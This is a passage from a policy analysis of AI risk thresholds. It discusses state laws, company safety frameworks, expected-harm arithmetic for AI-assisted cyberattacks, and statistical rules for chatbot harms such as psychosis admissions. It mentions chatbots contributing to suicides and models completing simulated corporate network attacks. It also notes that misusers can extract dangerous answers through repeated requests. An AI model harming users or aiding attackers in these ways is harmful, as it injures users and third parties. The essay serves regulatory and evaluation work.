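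California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). These figures set a minimum severity for an incident but no limit on its probability. SB 53 also counts only harm from a single incident, so 1,000 separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed would not meet the threshold. California can penalize a developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but not for missing a shared standard. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

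Those company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found them in 9 of 12 published policies. Some of these thresholds are too vague to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could "significantly help" expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company conceded that, read literally, many existing models already met it, and said it would probably revise the wording.

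Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks comes closest to a limit on harm. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the company doesn't say how much harm is severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with almost the same wording 4% on setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

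### Whether any government has set a failure rate

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a failure rate that developers must meet. They claim that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable AI risk in measurable terms, having considered the EU, China and the United States, as well as South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's treaty. Their claim seems right for serious harm from general-purpose AI, but it is too broad overall.

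China's 2024 technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* sets numerical limits for chatbots. Providers must test at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. These limits set acceptable failure rates for test answers, many of them on political subjects, rather than for injuries among users.

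The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems for driverless vehicles gives an indicative limit of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

General-purpose AI has no comparable accident record from which to derive a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and that the practices companies have since developed often fit poorly with established risk management.

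### Using a risk limit to choose a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues propose first setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and then working out which capabilities would push the risk above it. A risk threshold directly addresses the harm people care about, but nobody can yet estimate most AI risks reliably. Testers can measure capabilities much better, although a capability is only loosely related to the harm that follows.

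For example, a government might decide that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a terrorist attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts might estimate that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If all ten could use the model, it would reach the limit when it doubled each group's chance. The developer would look for a test score that corresponds to this doubling and make it the capability threshold. If safeguards kept nine of the groups from using the model, it would reach the limit only when it made the tenth group 11 times as likely to succeed.

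These inputs are very uncertain. If there were really 100 groups, the same test score would permit ten times the intended risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them until the estimates improve.

Even a rough risk threshold can be useful if a company sets it before seeing the results, because it is then harder for the company to persuade itself that any result is acceptable. Measuring harms in a common unit also helps a company notice if it tolerates far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But a company could still adjust its estimates until they fall below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one step of an attack, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

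Whoever sets the limit also has to state which dangers it covers. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide one danger into ten categories, accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each, and end up with a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

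### The 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, prefer setting cautious thresholds soon to waiting for precise ones. They consider the risk intolerable if a model is substantially more useful than existing sources, such as the internet and technical manuals, for planning or carrying out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. For cyberattacks, one of their thresholds is reached when a model has enough expertise to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. These are also capability limits. Some of their examples include likelihoods, but leave the numbers as *x*% and *y*%.

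They recommend a margin of safety, especially for models that anyone can download, because a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies of a model. For downloadable models, they suggest a threshold well below the ability of a human expert, for example halfway.

Raman and colleagues also warn against judging a new model only by comparing it with models already available. If each release adds 20% to the risk of the one before, and regulators accept every step, the risk will rise about sixfold after ten releases. Comparing a drug with the best alternative usually makes the standard stricter, but comparing an AI model with the most dangerous one on the market makes it looser, so what people could do without AI is a better baseline.

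Raman and colleagues' most debatable claim is that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Almost any powerful technology adds some tiny probability of a disaster, so regulators need to decide how small that probability must be before benefits can justify it. They want regulators to weigh benefits against risks below the intolerable level, but they don't say what that level is.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

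Anterola and colleagues go further and put numbers into the calculation. For each type of attack, they estimate

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 more attempts, with a 60% success rate. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across ten types of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public. They then adjust this figure for other forms of access.

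| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | less than $0.01 billion |

With $1 billion a year as a reference, only the last two forms of access would be acceptable. But the adjustments for access are assumptions, and so are the numbers for each type of attack. Anterola and colleagues chose those numbers to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders.

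The ransomware figure also assumes that AI does not help existing attackers. If it raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the formula would give $32 billion of added harm instead of $12 billion. The $1 billion reference is questionable too, because SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident, not to a year's total from millions of small crimes.

The calculation does not identify a dangerous level of capability either, because by the same method a much weaker model would add $49.9 billion a year, already about 50 times the reference. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on a test. A model crosses it by completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI introduced extra safeguards because GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's own cyber threshold,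 while Anthropic had no such threshold.

A shared test would remove that inconsistency, but the one Anterola and colleagues describe needs a better statistical rule. They require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result, but under the method they specify, a single success always meets this requirement. The test can also easily miss a dangerous model, because a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

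### Biological weapons and faster AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a limit. An attacker would have to complete several stages, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If the probability were 50% for planning and 1 in 1,000 for all later stages combined, perfect advice on planning would raise the overall probability only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Whether AI helps with the practical stages matters much more, and no established test measures this across the whole process.

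There is also almost no record of sophisticated attacks to check an estimate against. In Anthropic's trials, two successive models improved participants' scores on written plans 1.82-fold and 1.97-fold, just below the 2-fold warning level the company had chosen. But the trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the true effect could have been above or below 2-fold.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. The limit is five times the earlier trend for at least three months, which is meant to match existing company policies. OpenAI's threshold involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's involves a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues take to last a year. Three months at five times the normal pace and a year at double the pace both produce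 one extra year of progress.

Claude Mythos Preview reached a combined score of 161 across many tests, up from 145 for a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend, which is below the threshold. This limit is much easier to check than one on expected harm, but it can detect an acceleration only after it has happened. A fast pace may also be safe or dangerous, depending on what the new models can do.

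### Frequent injuries and rare catastrophes

Limits per user suit harms that affect people one at a time, but they can miss a small chance of a mass disaster. Suppose an AI system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people, many of whom might never have used it. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year. If the system has 100 million users, that is one death per million users, which is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000 per user.

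Monitoring would not reveal the danger in time. The system has a 99.9% chance of running for ten years without a disaster, and ten safe years would show only that the yearly probability of a disaster was probably below about 1 in 4.

Expected harm can take such disasters into account, but the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If each of the 100 million users gains one day of full health a year, the total benefit is about 274,000 QALYs. At 30 QALYs per death, the 100 expected deaths are a loss of 3,000 QALYs, so the benefit looks about 90 times as large as the harm. If the yearly probability of disaster is actually 1 in 100, the expected loss is 300,000 QALYs and the system does more harm than good.

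Many regulators also set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. This range is so wide that an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit. For catastrophes, capability tests and safeguards are therefore a more practical basis for rules than a count of injured users, even though the link between capability and harm is uncertain.

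### A complete rule for one chatbot harm

A rule for more frequent harms has to specify which events to count, in which people, over what period and against what comparison. It also has to set the limit, the confidence required and what happens if the limit is exceeded. The table shows such a rule for emergency hospital admissions with psychosis or mania, using numbers that are only illustrative.

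| Part of the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Event | A first emergency admission with psychosis or mania, according to medical records |
| Denominator | Adults who start using the chatbot |
| Window | 12 months from first use |
| Comparator | Non-users of similar age and with a similar history of illness |
| Limit | 1 extra admission per 10,000 users |
| Confidence | 95% upper and lower bounds on the excess risk |
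| Consequence if the upper bound is below the limit | The company may continue as before |
| Consequence if the lower bound is above the limit | The company must make the chatbot safer or restrict its use |
| Consequence in all other cases | The company may continue but must collect more data by a fixed date |

Suppose that 560 of 1 million users have such an admission, compared with 500 of 1 million non-users. The excess of 0.6 per 10,000 is below the limit, but its upper bound is about 1.1, so the company has to collect more data. If the rates stay the same with 2 million people in each group, the upper bound falls just below 1 and the chatbot passes.

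At this background rate, the comparison would need about 620,000 people in each group to give a chatbot that added no risk an 80% chance of passing. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, but a small company's product might not. The regulator could give small companies a looser interim limit, as the FDA once did for makers of new diabetes drugs. The comparison would also have to account for people who use a chatbot more because they are already becoming ill.

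The limit of 1 in 10,000 also needs a justification. If an admission and its aftermath reduce a person's health by 0.5 QALYs, the average loss at the limit is about 26 minutes of full health per user. Many people probably gain more than that from a chatbot in a year. If the average gain is one day of full health, the losses would equal the gains at a rate of about 1 in 180, far above the limit.

A stricter limit makes sense if users could get the same benefit from a safer chatbot. The extra admissions would then be as hard to justify as liver failure from troglitazone was once patients had two safer drugs. The regulator would need to review the limit as chatbots improved, because a previously acceptable rate might become easy to avoid.

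### Objections to limits on AI harm

One objection is that nobody can add up the benefits of a general-purpose chatbot. A drug has a stated use, but people ask the same chatbot about recipes, tax forms and loneliness. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit should accompany each death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI because it leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries. But regulators can often avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same chatbot. If users find both equally helpful and one leads to fewer hospital admissions, regulators can choose between them without knowing the total benefit.

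This doesn't help people who are harmed by somebody else's use of AI, such as fraud victims. They have not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the system. A regulator could count them separately and apply a lower limit, as Britain's HSE does for members of the public. The denominator would have to be the whole population, because nobody knows how many people criminals have targeted.

Deliberate misuse also makes failure rates less stable, because people who want dangerous instructions look for weaknesses and share what works. If a chatbot wrongly answers 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, someone who sends 10,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A per-request limit is therefore the wrong kind of limit for misuse. It would be better to measure how often skilled testers succeed with a fixed amount of time and money, and to repeat the test as new attacks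 appear.

A company might respond to a limit by not looking for harm. Applying the limit to the upper confidence bound reduces this temptation, because a company with little data will have a high bound and cannot meet a strict limit. An independent party must still check that the company would have noticed any cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would make concealment harder. Raman and colleagues add that regulators should not penalize a company merely because a sensitive test detected a small increase in risk.

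Finally, even a low rate can injure many people. One extra admission per 10,000 users each year would mean 50,000 extra admissions among 500 million users. A cap on the total would penalize companies for having more users, since two companies with 250 million users each could meet a cap that one company with 500 million would break. The total is more useful for deciding how much a company should spend on safety. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents half of the extra admissions, a company with 500 million users would pay $400 for each one prevented, while a company with 500,000 users would pay $400,000.

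### Approving AI systems like drugs

None of the American or European laws above requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Drug law requires approval before sale, which gives companies a strong reason to pay for large studies, such as the trials of the later rotavirus vaccines. An AI developer has less reason to pay for a study that size if it can sell the product without one.

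Approval would also give someone other than the seller the final decision. Raman and colleagues favour a version in which developers must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe. They expect it to encourage staged releases, which would make oversight easier.

The strongest reason against drug-style approval is the pace of AI development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April. If each model had needed a 12-month review, about the median for standard drugs in 2003, Opus 4.5 would have reached the public in November 2026. Users would also have waited an extra year for any safety improvements.

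It is also unclear what the regulator would be approving, since a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses. Approval might reassure people too much, because tests before release can miss harms from chatbots that are rare or slow to appear, as they do with drugs.

Bommasani and colleagues emphasize disclosure, outside evaluation and a system for reporting adverse events after release. They argue that such reports could show where existing regulators have the power to act and where they need more. This approach would interfere less with new products than licensing would, but reports alone cannot measure a rate, and the first users would still bear the risk.

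The case for prior approval is strongest where a product has a defined purpose or the company cannot withdraw it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression can be tested against other treatments, much like a drug. A powerful model that anyone can download should be checked before release because a later ban would not remove the copies people already have.

For other chatbots, a regulator could instead require staged release. A company with 100 million users might first give a new version to 1 million of them and expand only if emergency admissions in the first month stayed below an interim limit. This would catch some harms early without delaying every update for a year, but harms that take years to develop would still appear only after most users had the new version.
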